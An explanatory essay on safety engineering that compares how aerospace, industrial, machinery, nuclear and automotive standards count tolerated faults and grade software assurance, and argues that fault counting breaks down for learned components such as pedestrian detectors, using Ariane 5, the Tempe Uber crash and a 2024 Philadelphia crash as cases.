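The standard also separates simple devices from complex ones. Engineers know every way in which a simple device, such as a relay, can fail, how it will behave when it does and roughly how often this happens. A device that falls short on any of these points is complex, and most devices with a microprocessor are in this group. For complex devices, the 2010 edition sets these maximum levels:

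| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates 0 faults | Tolerates 1 fault | Tolerates 2 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 per cent | Not allowed | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 60 to 90 per cent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 90 to 99 per cent | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 99 per cent or more | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

The transmitter with a fraction of 92 per cent can therefore support Level 2 alone, Level 3 in a two-out-of-three group, and Level 4 in a group of three where any one is enough. Below 99 per cent, a simple device generally gets one level more than a complex one for the same count.

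These levels are upper limits. The designer must also calculate the probability that the whole function fails, show that it is low enough for the level, and follow development rules meant to control systematic faults. Three transmitters with high failure rates may qualify for Level 4 under the table but reach only Level 2 under the calculation.

A designer can raise the safe failure fraction without removing any dangerous failures. If a redesign of the transmitter added 7,000 safe failures per billion hours, the fraction would rise to 7,920 ÷ 8,000, or 99 per cent. A single transmitter could then support Level 3 instead of Level 2, even though it would still have 80 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours and would shut the plant down unnecessarily far more often. The 2010 edition limits this by excluding failures that have no effect on the safety function, but failures that cause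 needless shutdowns still raise the fraction.

The same edition introduced an alternative route that does not use the fraction. It is open to devices with good reliability data from actual use, collected according to recognised standards. Engineers must allow for uncertainty in the data and be more than 90 per cent confident that the system meets the failure probability required for its level. A complex device's self-checks must also detect at least 60 per cent of its dangerous failures.

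The alternative route uses field data in place of the safe failure fraction, but it still sets a minimum fault count. Level 4 requires tolerance of two faults, and Level 3 requires tolerance of one. Level 2 requires tolerance of one if the plant needs the function more than once a year or continuously, and otherwise none. Level 1 requires none. Some designs can reach a higher level on this route than on the main one, and others only a lower level. Two complex devices with a safe failure fraction of 70 per cent, either of which can perform the function alone, can reach only Level 2 on the main route but may reach Level 3 with field data. A single complex device with a safe failure fraction of 99 per cent can reach Level 3 on the main route but not on the alternative one, however good its field data, because it has no second device to tolerate a fault.

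An exception similar to NASA's applies to simple devices. If the additional channel would introduce new failures and make the plant less safe overall, the designer may use a safer arrangement with a lower count.

### Machinery: what happens to the first fault

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls on machines, sorts designs into five categories. In Categories B, 1 and 2, a single fault can disable the safety function. Category B relies on sound basic design, and Category 1 relies on components and principles with a good record. In Category 2, the machine tests the safety function at intervals, but the function can still be lost between tests.

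Categories 3 and 4 both tolerate any single fault, but Category 4 is stricter about undetected faults. Suppose a press has two switches in series that each cut power to the motor when a worker opens the guard. If the contacts of one switch weld together, the other still stops the press. In Category 3, the control system must detect the welded switch where reasonably practicable, but some faults may stay hidden, and together they may disable the safety function. In Category 4, the system must detect the first fault by the next time the safety function is needed. If that is impossible, the function must still work as undetected faults accumulate.

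Counting faults alone would therefore give Categories 3 and 4 the same level, although Category 4 protects much better against accumulated faults. The FAA's rule on latent failures addresses this weakness by limiting probabilities, while the machinery standard includes fault detection in its category definitions.

The category is only one input to the final grade, a "performance level" from a to e, with e the strictest. Engineers also consider how long each channel runs on average before a dangerous failure, what share of dangerous failures the self-checks detect, and the design's precautions against common-cause failures. Category 4 requires channels that run for a long time between dangerous failures and self-checks that detect at least 99 per cent of those failures. Two machines in Category 3 can have different performance levels because one has better switches or more thorough self-checks.

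### Nuclear power: one failure on the worst day

The single-failure criterion in US nuclear regulations requires a safety system to work even if one of its components fails. The regulations count several failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure. They distinguish active components, such as pumps and valves that must move or change state, from passive ones, such as pipes, and designers consider a failure of each kind in turn.

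Tolerating one failure is a strict requirement because designers must assume the failure happens during an accident. Designers of the system that cools the reactor core in an emergency assume that a cooling pipe has broken, the plant has lost its connection to the electricity grid, and one component then fails. They have to consider the component whose loss would do the most harm. If a plant needs one emergency pump after a pipe breaks, it must have at least two, with separate emergency power supplies.

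Automatic reactor shutdown systems must also keep their minimum redundancy when one channel is out of service for maintenance, unless the operator can show in some other way that the system remains reliable enough. Many plants therefore use four channels and shut the reactor down when any two signal a shutdown. With one channel out for testing and another failed, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. This arrangement tolerates two faults by the ordinary definition, but the plant reserves one of the two for maintenance.

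In all five fields, the count has at least one companion requirement:

| Rule | What counts as one fault | Faults to tolerate | Companion requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-8719.29, crewed spacecraft | A failed component, such as a whole computer or power bus; operator slips have their own count | At least 1 | Limits on the probability of losing the crew; an analysis to decide whether to tolerate more |
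| FAA section 25.1309, airliners | One failure, or any set of failures not shown to be independent | 1, for catastrophic conditions | About one in a billion per flight hour or less; limits on hidden failures |
| IEC 61508, industrial protection systems | A fault in the hardware that performs the safety function | 0 to 2, depending on the level claimed and the route | Safe failure fraction or field data; a limit on the probability of failure; controls on systematic faults |
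| ISO 13849, machinery | A fault in a safety-related part of the controls | 0 in Categories B, 1 and 2; 1 in Categories 3 and 4 | Time to dangerous failure; detection of faults; precautions against common-cause failures |
| US single-failure criterion, nuclear plants | A failed component, with any failures that follow from the same occurrence | 1 | For emergency core cooling, a pipe break and loss of grid power at the same time; for automatic shutdown, an allowance for a channel under maintenance |

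## How is software graded when it has no random faults to count?

Software does not wear out, so if a program goes wrong, somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Every copy of the program shares this mistake, which is called a systematic fault, so a fault count made for hardware is misleading when all the redundant channels run the same program. Engineers deal with this partly by grading how carefully people develop the software, and partly by giving credit to designs in which separately developed parts would have to go wrong together before the system fails.

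### Ariane 5: two healthy units and one mistake

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which work out a rocket's orientation and velocity from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The units had identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran in parallel as a standby, and the main flight computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The pair could therefore tolerate one hardware fault.

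The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the rocket's loss to a number conversion that failed about 37 seconds into the launch sequence. Software in both the active and standby inertial reference units converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format that can hold nothing above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and it was too large. The standby unit shut down. Within 72 milliseconds, the active unit shut down for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, the rocket veered off course and began to break up, and its self-destruct system fired.

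The calculation belonged to a routine that aligns the unit on the launch pad, and it had no purpose after lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had kept the routine running for about 40 seconds of flight so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or a large margin made an overflow impossible in the other three. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory.

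No hardware had failed in either unit. The Board blamed a culture within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting a unit down and handing over to the standby makes sense when a chip fails, because the standby's chip probably works. But the standby had the same software and nearly the same inputs, so it had already failed in the same way. A correct list of possible faults would have included the program both units shared. The smallest cut set had one member, so the pair had level 0, and adding identical units would not have changed that.

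*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a near miss in 2020, when an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. This disabled its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. No one had seen this problem in more than 8.7 million flight cycles with the software.

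Identical programs can still behave differently if they receive different inputs, for example from sensors in different places on the aircraft. This helps when only one unusual pattern of bits triggers the mistake, but much less when the trigger is a situation such as crossing the Equator, because working sensors will all give roughly the same readings.

### Grading the development work

DO-178C, the standard aircraft makers use for software, grades the work of writing and checking a program by how severe the effects of a malfunction could be. Level A is for catastrophic effects and Level D is for minor ones. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, lists Level B for hazardous effects and Level C for major ones. Level E is for software whose malfunction has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, Level B has 69, Level C has 62 and Level E has none. The higher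 levels also require more independence between the people who do the work and those who check it.

The testing objectives show how the levels differ. Suppose a line of code raises the ground spoilers if the system is armed and either the left or the right wheels are turning. At Level C, tests must run every statement, and one test in which the spoilers rise is enough for this line. At Level B, every decision must also come out both ways, so the testers add a case in which the spoilers stay down. At Level A, the tests must show in addition that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least four cases here:

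| Armed | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two cases differ only in whether the system is armed, the first and third only in the left wheels, and the last two only in the right wheels.

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software in industrial protection systems, lists techniques that are recommended or highly recommended at particular Safety Integrity Levels. It highly recommends tests that run every statement from Level 2, tests of both outcomes of every branch from Level 3, and the check on individual conditions at Level 4. Developers must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. Ashmore and colleagues note the standard's warning that no algorithm for combining the techniques will be correct for every application.

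Regulators grade software by the rigour of its development because they have no failure rate to use. A program fails when its inputs reach a mistake, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur. On Ariane 5, the normal trajectory produced them. Careful development lowers the probability that the mistake exists, which is the factor in Rushby's product that testing cannot supply at very low failure rates.

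Regulators and manufacturers disagree about how far an assurance level can replace a probability. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed in 2016 to treat confidence in the development process as a safety objective alongside the probability limits. Its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records the objections. Airbus did not accept that assigning a level was a safety objective. Boeing warned that readers might infer a link between a level and a probability of failure, and EASA agreed. Another commenter pointed out that a development error can defeat identical redundant systems without any failure occurring. EASA withdrew the text as too controversial for that rule change, but maintained that for development errors "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence, such as Level A.

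An airliner therefore has to satisfy two separate requirements. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to random breakdowns, and Level A applies to mistakes. Neither can be converted into the other, and nobody can infer from "Level A" how often a program will fail.

### Credit for separate development: functional failure sets

Building everything to Level A is expensive, and two separately developed defences may be safer than one very thoroughly checked program. Aviation engineers account for this using ARP4754A, an industry guide to developing aircraft systems, since revised as ARP4754B. Steve Beland of Boeing explained the rules while the drafting committee was still settling them, in slides that describe a "delicate consensus".

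The rules use what Beland (2008), in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, calls a functional failure set. Its members are one or more functions, or items of software or hardware, whose misbehaviour leads to a given failure condition. The set resembles a minimal cut set, but its members can go wrong through development mistakes as well as breakdowns.

Suppose an autopilot could push an airliner's nose down close to the ground, which would be catastrophic. One function computes the commands, and a monitor disconnects the autopilot if the aircraft moves outside set limits. Both have to go wrong for the aircraft to crash. The engineers then work as follows:

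1. They classify the failure condition as catastrophic, which makes the overall function Level A.
2. They find the functional failure sets. If a set has only one member, or its members are not independent, Level A applies to all of it. Here the set has two members, command and monitor.
3. If the two are independent, the engineers may develop one to Level A and the other to a lower level, or both to Level B. Any further members may also have lower levels, but nothing in the set may go below Level C.
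4. They check what each member could do by itself. If a needless disconnection could be hazardous, the monitor needs at least Level B, even if the command function is at Level A.
5. They carry out the overall integration at Level A, whichever option they choose.
6. They assign levels to the software and hardware in each function, using the same row of the table, the one for catastrophic conditions.

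The last step prevents engineers from applying the credit repeatedly. For a hazardous condition, which normally needs Level B, the rules accept two independent members at Level C. If engineers could apply this to each Level B half of the autopilot, four Level C items would protect against a catastrophe. Beland jokingly calls this "DALgebra", after the abbreviation for design assurance level. However many times engineers divide a catastrophic function, each set must still contain at least one Level A member or two Level B members.

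The credit depends on two kinds of independence. Functional independence means the members have different functions and requirements, so one wrong or misread requirement does not affect both. Design independence means the designs differ, which protects against shared mistakes in software, hardware, programming languages and design tools. Putting the computers in separate bays helps protect against fire or a burst pipe but does not earn a lower development level.

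A design may have one kind of independence without the other. If the command and monitor functions have different requirements but run on a common computer design, that design stays at Level A. If two teams write different programs from one set of requirements, the programs may be at Level B, but the people who write the requirements must still work to Level A. Beland notes that two Level B items do not easily make a Level A function, and that the committee did not mean to endorse writing several versions of one program as a general method.

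Airliner makers had reason to be cautious about relying on differences between programs. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, each with a control channel and a monitoring channel, and four different programs to run them. Airbus developed all four to the strictest level of the time and treated the differences as an extra precaution. On Boeing's 7J7 project, separate programming teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The later 777 has three identical primary flight computers. Each runs three versions of the software on three types of processor, each with its own compiler, and most of the difference between the versions comes from the processors and compilers. DO-178C warns that engineers usually cannot measure how different two programs are, and experiments on independently written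 programs have found more shared faults than chance would produce.

The rules also accept a catastrophic function with a single Level A member, though Beland says that regulators may examine it more closely. One development mistake in that member could be enough to cause the catastrophe. The architecture credit is therefore optional. ARP4754A lets designers use a count of members to lower the rigour, but does not require them to tolerate a mistake.

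### Dividing a Level D requirement in a car

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar rule called decomposition. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is a typical hazard at Level D, the strictest level. The requirement might be that the car can always brake when the driver presses the pedal. Engineers can meet it with two systems, for example an electronic brake controller and a separate backup, and develop each to Level B. They label each system B(D) to show that it belongs to a Level D requirement.

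Each system must satisfy the original requirement by itself. If the controller needed the backup's help to stop the car, a mistake in either would leave the car without adequate brakes. The engineers must also show that the two systems are sufficiently independent. They look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or software library, and for ways a failure in one could spread to the other. Two copies of one program do not count as independent. Integrating the two systems remains Level D work, and the limits on random hardware failures also stay at Level D.

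Engineers can also divide level D into C(D) and A(D), or into D(D) and a part developed under ordinary quality management. Unlike the aviation rules, ISO 26262 lets them divide a part again, so they can split C(D) into B(D) and A(D). IEC 61508 is stricter. If a safety function fails only when two independent elements both have systematic faults, engineers may claim one level more for the pair than each element has, but only once.

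These exchanges are agreed conventions, not results derived from failure data. Since a Level B program has no known failure rate, nobody can calculate that two of them equal one program at Level A or D. The exchanges are only as good as the evidence that the two parts will not share a mistake. Whether a learned component can earn the same credit is a further question, because the rules were developed for parts that engineers specify and design.

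### NASA's arguments over backup software

The Space Shuttle had four computers running the same flight software. Because one mistake in that software could have stopped all four, the programme added a fifth computer with independently developed code for ascent and re-entry, and the crew could switch to it. The 2003 human-rating rule required independently developed, redundant software for controlling a spacecraft in such phases.

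The commercial rockets intended for the Orbital Space Plane had no backup of this kind, and the programme argued that it could reach the same reliability by other means. The 2005 rule accepted alternatives, such as using the spacecraft's own guidance to back up the rocket's, or compiling nearly identical source code separately for different processors. Separate compilation offers some protection against compiler and processor faults but very little against a wrong requirement.

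The Constellation programme then studied the question and reached opposite answers for its two vehicles. The Ares team concluded that its rocket did not need backup software, because the flight was short and the code's size, complexity and coding techniques kept the risk low enough. The Orion team wanted a backup for its capsule that used different hardware and software from the primary system. This backup would cover launch, re-entry and critical manoeuvres in orbit, and do only enough to get the crew through the emergency while the primary software recovered. The crew would also have manual controls for essentials such as breathing, communication and electrical power. According to NASA, this is why the 2008 rule stopped requiring redundant software and instead required some way to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software.

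The argument against a backup for Ares relied partly on the short flight. A shorter flight reduces the chance of a random breakdown, but Ariane 5's software failed in under a minute because of a mistake that every launch on that trajectory would have reached. The case against a backup therefore depended mainly on the quality of the code.

Today the software engineering handbook page NASA's *HR-31* applies the requirement to tolerate one failure to software and hardware alike. Careful development is mandatory, but it does not by itself satisfy the requirement. For each catastrophic hazard that a common software failure could cause, the project chooses one of three strategies, in descending order of effectiveness:

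- **Tolerate the failure.** The spacecraft avoids the catastrophe without the failed software, for example through a dissimilar backup, a limited but safe mode or direct manual control.
- **Recover in time.** The software restarts, or the crew or ground repairs it, before the catastrophe would occur. A system with no redundancy can meet the requirement in this way.
- **Accept the risk.** The project applies for a variance for that particular hazard and explains why flying is still justified. NASA does not approve blanket variances.

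Recovery depends on how much time is available. A computer that takes 30 seconds to restart may be acceptable while a spacecraft is coasting in orbit but useless during a landing burn.

Restarting the software may also do nothing. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* collects 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, and NASA's bulletin *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) summarises the results. In 85 per cent of the incidents the software produced wrong output, and in the rest it stopped producing output. Rebooting was ineffective against wrong output. In 40 per cent of cases the cause was missing code, often because nobody had foreseen the situation. The collection covers only serious incidents, so it does not give the proportions for software errors in general. The results suggest that a backup should differ from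 the primary software in its requirements and tests as well as its code. The bulletin recommends this, and also recommends keeping the backup simple.

### Reinhardt's levels: counting the mistakes

Derek Reinhardt proposed a way to make the count of systematic faults part of the level itself. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of Australian military aircraft projects, objects that existing assurance levels describe the development process and have no explicit meaning for the product. His "architectural safety assurance level", or ASAL, states how many different systematic faults it would take to bring about a failure condition:

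| Severity of the failure condition | Level | Systematic faults needed to cause it | Equivalent fault tolerance number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | ASAL 3 | At least three, all diverse | 2 |
| Hazardous or major | ASAL 2 | At least two, diverse | 1 |
| Minor | ASAL 1 | At least one | 0 |
| No safety effect | ASAL 0 | No requirement | None |

Two faults are diverse if triggering one does not automatically trigger the other. In practice, they have to be in independent components, or at different layers of the system where each layer can catch problems that the layer below misses.

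At ASAL 3, the first defence is in the software or hardware item. In Reinhardt's fictional transport aircraft, for example, the software checks one attitude sensor against another and against the aircraft's motion. The second defence can be in an isolated partition of the same item or elsewhere in the same equipment box, such as in a separate monitor. The third is in the box or the wider system, such as an analogue backup.

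He chose three layers because a single defence always leaves too much unknown, and because nobody could show that two systematic faults together are "extremely improbable". Each extra layer has fewer kinds of problem to recognise, and the outermost needs to detect only that a function has stopped or is misbehaving. The aircraft he examined also tended to have triple protection against catastrophic conditions. His argument rests on existing practice and plausibility, so it does not show that three faults together are rare enough.

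The count does not specify how good each defence must be, so Reinhardt adds a second scale, the "claims safety assurance level" (CSAL). CSAL 0 means no assurance, 1 limited, 2 nominal and 3 near absolute. CSAL 4, absolute assurance, is an unreachable upper limit. Each required defence must have a CSAL equal to the architecture's ASAL, so all three defences in an ASAL 3 system need CSAL 3.

Reinhardt's scheme differs most from ARP4754A in how it treats independent defences. ARP4754A lets two independent members drop from Level A to Level B, which Reinhardt criticises because it reduces the evidence about the parts that provide the protection. In his framework, extra defences never lower the standard for the required ones, and a single program, however good, is never enough for a catastrophic condition. This approach requires more equipment and more evidence. Added layers can also interfere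 with one another, so he requires assurance for any extra defence that might.

Reinhardt tested the framework through a workshop, a survey, comparisons with real aircraft and past project data, and trials as an audit and contract-evaluation aid. He could not apply it in full to a live project, and he concluded that the evidence for its benefits was not yet definitive.

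## Why does fault counting break down for learned components?

Reinhardt could count systematic faults because each one was a distinct mistake, such as a wrong requirement, that somebody could find and correct. To do the same for the example car's pedestrian detector, engineers would first have to decide what to count. For a unit to be useful, two people who examine the same detector should get the same count, and that count should indicate how likely the detector is to miss a pedestrian. The obvious candidates are the network's weights, the bugs in its training, the bad labels in its data and its wrong outputs.

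### Weights, bugs, labels and outputs

A trained network has a fixed number of weights, but nobody can say which are faulty, because no specification states what any single weight should be. A pressure sensor, by contrast, is wrong when it reports 80 bar and the true pressure is 40. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that retraining the same network on the same data may produce a very different set of weights that behaves similarly. If engineers compared the two sets weight by weight, most of the weights in one would look wrong beside the other.

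A weight that changes after training, for example because of a memory fault, is easier to judge because engineers can compare it with its original value. They can count these faults. Salay and colleagues classify a similar case, a connection that changes at random, as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. But a detector with intact weights can still miss people, so a count of zero such faults is poor evidence that it will detect them.

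The training process can also contain bugs. Salay and colleagues list faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm and the training set as specific to machine learning. Suppose a script shifts every marked box ten pixels to the left before training. An engineer can find this mistake, count it as one fault and correct it. Correcting it will probably improve the detector, but engineers must test it to learn by how much, because the mistake slightly changed many weights. A different bug, which drops one image in a hundred, may have no measurable effect.

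Assurance of conventional software depends on the fact that a program with no faults cannot fail, which is why Rushby's product works. A learned detector would still miss some people even if its training code had no bugs, so confidence in that code does much less to assure the detector.

Reviewers can count bad labels by checking every image. In a set of 100,000, they might find 500 in which a pedestrian has no bounding box. If those 500 are scattered at random, the network may learn almost as well as it would have without them. If only 50 pedestrians lack boxes but all of them are in wheelchairs, the network may learn to ignore wheelchair users, so the smaller number could do more harm. Reviewers may also get different counts because they disagree about whether a child in a pushchair or a man standing beside his bicycle is a pedestrian. Nobody can count the images missing from the set. Salay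 and colleagues note that a training set is necessarily incomplete, and that the situations most important for safety may be under-represented in it because they are often rare.

Wrong outputs have the closest connection to safety, and anyone can count them in a test with labelled images, but the total depends on how long the test runs. A detector that processes ten frames a second and misses a visible person in 1 per cent of them makes about 360 errors in an hour with somebody in view. A claim that it "tolerates one wrong output" would hold for roughly the first ten seconds. The test does yield a useful figure, the number of errors per frame or per demand, but this rate measures the effects of whatever is wrong with the detector without identifying any causes that an engineer could count.

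### An error rate that starts above zero

Salay and colleagues conclude that a fault in a learned component can only raise its error rate. Whatever went wrong in training, the component fails in one way, by giving an incorrect output for some input. Because most software fails in the same way, they see no need to change how ISO 26262 analyses failures.

Fault counting breaks down for learned components because they make errors even when they have no faults. Salay and colleagues say that engineers must assume a learned component will fail from time to time. Even level 0 requires the safety property to hold when no unit is faulty. If the property is that the car's list of objects includes every person in its path, a single fault-free detector will sometimes violate it, so the detector does not reach even level 0. A system with more detectors still does not strictly reach level 0, because three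 fault-free detectors can all miss the same person.

When fault counting fails for conventional software, assessors can grade the rigour of its development instead. Salay and colleagues examined how far this approach carries over to learned components, and found that about 40 per cent of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 specifies for developing individual software units do not apply at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a network of weights. Other techniques apply directly, especially tests that treat the component as a closed box.

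Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that safety techniques developed for hardware are unsuitable for AI. These include fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. The techniques assume that parts have clear functions, break at random, and have measured failure rates and repair times. Software fails because of its design, and Khlaaf argues that looking for random failures will not uncover the design problems. The techniques also examine parts one at a time, so they can miss harm caused by interactions between working parts. She recommends analysing the whole system in a stated operating domain.

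Her argument is strong against assigning a learned component a failure rate as if it were a relay, but weaker against using a fault tree without rates. An engineer can still write "the detector misses a pedestrian" at the bottom of a tree and see that this event alone leads to a collision. But the tree doesn't show when the event happens, which is most of what an engineer needs to know about a component that makes errors without faults.

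Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, identify further assumptions of conventional safety engineering that stop holding: that a responsible human can take over, that the system behaves predictably enough to test, that its surroundings are well defined, and that somebody has written a complete specification beforehand. Automatic emergency braking breaks the first because it has to act faster than a driver can. Pedestrian detectors have trouble meeting the last because nobody has managed to write a full rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues suggest that people recognise such categories partly from examples, so a complete specification may be impossible in principle. Partial specifications are still useful. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, for instance, software can discard any bounding box that implies a taller one.

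### Functional insufficiency

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. These come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the system is not good enough at its task, and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts the chain of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues to such cases. In the example car it might run as follows:

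1. The training images include few people in dark coats at dusk. This is the underlying cause.
2. The trained network is therefore poor at recognising such people, which is the insufficiency.
3. A man in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk. Burton calls an input of this kind a triggering condition, because it exposes the insufficiency.
4. The network produces no box for him, which is an error.
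5. Later software fails to compensate, for example by remembering where he was a moment ago, and the car does not brake.

Burton keeps this chain apart from faults in the computer that runs the network, which existing standards for hardware and software already cover.

An insufficiency resembles a systematic fault in that every copy of the car has it, but it can exist when nobody has made an identifiable mistake. The team may have collected a sensible range of images, trained the network correctly and reached its targets. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (*Frontiers in Computer Science*, 2023) traces insufficiencies to the complexity of the environment, the task and the system. It also distinguishes insufficient performance from an insufficient specification, which covers less than the developers intended. For instance, they may have wanted the car to protect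 everybody on foot but never considered people pushing bicycles.

Insufficiencies are no easier to count than the other candidates. "Poor at recognising dark coats at dusk" could be one insufficiency, or several if the detector's performance differs between black and navy, between adults and children, or between 20 and 40 metres. Brightness and distance vary continuously, so no natural boundary separates one weakness from the next. According to Burton, ISO 21448 asks developers to set quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, which he formulates as a minimum probability that the output is acceptable, given the conditions the system should work in.

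### Four kinds of non-discrete failure

A failure is non-discrete when there is no sharp line between working and failed. The term covers four different problems, and a detector can have any one of them without the others.

A detector's errors vary in size, and its box can be a few centimetres or several metres from the person it should surround. Hardware errors vary too, and engineers handle them by setting a tolerance, such as 2 bar for the pressure sensor. For a detector, the acceptable error depends on the scene. Half a metre may not matter when the person is in the middle of the lane, but it may matter a great deal when she is standing at the kerb. Burton therefore says a safety requirement has to state the permitted deviation from the truth, as well as the distances at which the car must see people and how much of them may be hidden.

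A detector can miss someone even when nothing in it is broken, and not only in strange images. Rueß and Burton note that a network can give the wrong answer even for images it was trained on, because training is an approximate search.

A learned component's errors can be concentrated in certain conditions. Suppose 5 per cent of the people a car meets are out at dusk, and the detector misses 15 per cent of them but only about 0.26 per cent of everybody else. Its average miss rate is 1 per cent, which describes neither group. Unlike a broken sensor, which stays broken until somebody repairs it, the detector gets worse every evening and recovers without repair. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a possible case on real roads in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It identified nine incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, one of them fatal,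 in conditions such as glare or airborne particles that reduce what the cameras can see. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not recognise that its vision was impaired or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA has not finished investigating, and in March 2026 it moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis.

A detector's error rate can rise gradually even though its weights stay the same, because the world around it changes. For example, people start riding a new kind of scooter, or a city repaints its crossings. There is no specific moment when a fault occurs. A pressure sensor can drift too, but a mechanic can check it against a known pressure. Checking a detector requires new images from the road and people to label them, and record-keeping can fall behind. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA found that limits in the company's data and labelling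 had prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, and it believed this could have led to under-reporting.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried one lidar unit (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras, which technicians had recalibrated five days earlier. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

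The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
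| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It therefore could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road, and treated it as stationary or, if it was classified as a vehicle or bicycle, predicted that it would follow its lane. The software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only after continuously classifying them as a pedestrian.

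By the time the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer steer around the pedestrian. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

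The brakes and sensors were good enough to prevent the crash. The car was more than 100 metres away at the first detection, and it needed about 40 metres to stop under Uber's own braking limits.

An investigator might reasonably count the rule that discarded the object's history as one fault in this system, since engineers had chosen it and Uber later changed it. The one-second pause and the refusal to brake hard could be two more. These were ordinary design decisions, so the crash cannot be blamed entirely on imperfect recognition, learned or otherwise. The misclassifications are much harder to count. They could be a single failure to recognise a pedestrian, or five changes of label plus the several between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. Some of the labels may not even have been wrong, because "bicycle" is partly right for a woman pushing one.

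### Philadelphia, 2024

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a crash in Philadelphia involving a system already on sale. In the early hours of 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering itself and controlling its own speed on a motorway while the driver was supposed to supervise. It hit a stationary car at 72 mph and pushed it into another. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

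The Ford combined camera and radar data to detect vehicles ahead and rated its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system detected no vehicle in its path. At 0.4 seconds it detected a stationary one 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0. But an image saved by the forward camera one second before impact showed the stopped car about 30 metres away. The readings that would have revealed a blocked camera were normal, and automatic braking was switched on.

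The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond. It attributed this to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone, which stemmed from relying too much on the automation. It also concluded that responding to a stationary vehicle at night, while travelling at motorway speed, was probably beyond the collision avoidance system's capabilities. On that view, the system did not depart from its required behaviour, so an analyst could record no fault and no failure in the detector, even though it did not detect a car that the system's camera had photographed.

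### Two cars with the same fault tolerance

Engineers could try to avoid the question of causes by counting channels instead. Suppose two cars each have three pedestrian detectors, and each car brakes if at least two of its detectors report a person. Both designs tolerate one fault, as the three pressure sensors do.

Each detector misses 1 person in 100 in the first car and 1 in a million in the second. If the detectors make their errors independently, the formula for the pressure sensors, 3p² − 2p³, gives the probability that the car misses a person. This is 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000, for the first car and about 3 in a trillion for the second. The first car's risk is roughly a hundred million times the second's, although both have the same fault tolerance number. In a fleet of a million cars that each meet a person in their path once a week, the first design would miss about 15,500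 people a year, and the second would miss one person in roughly 6,000 years.

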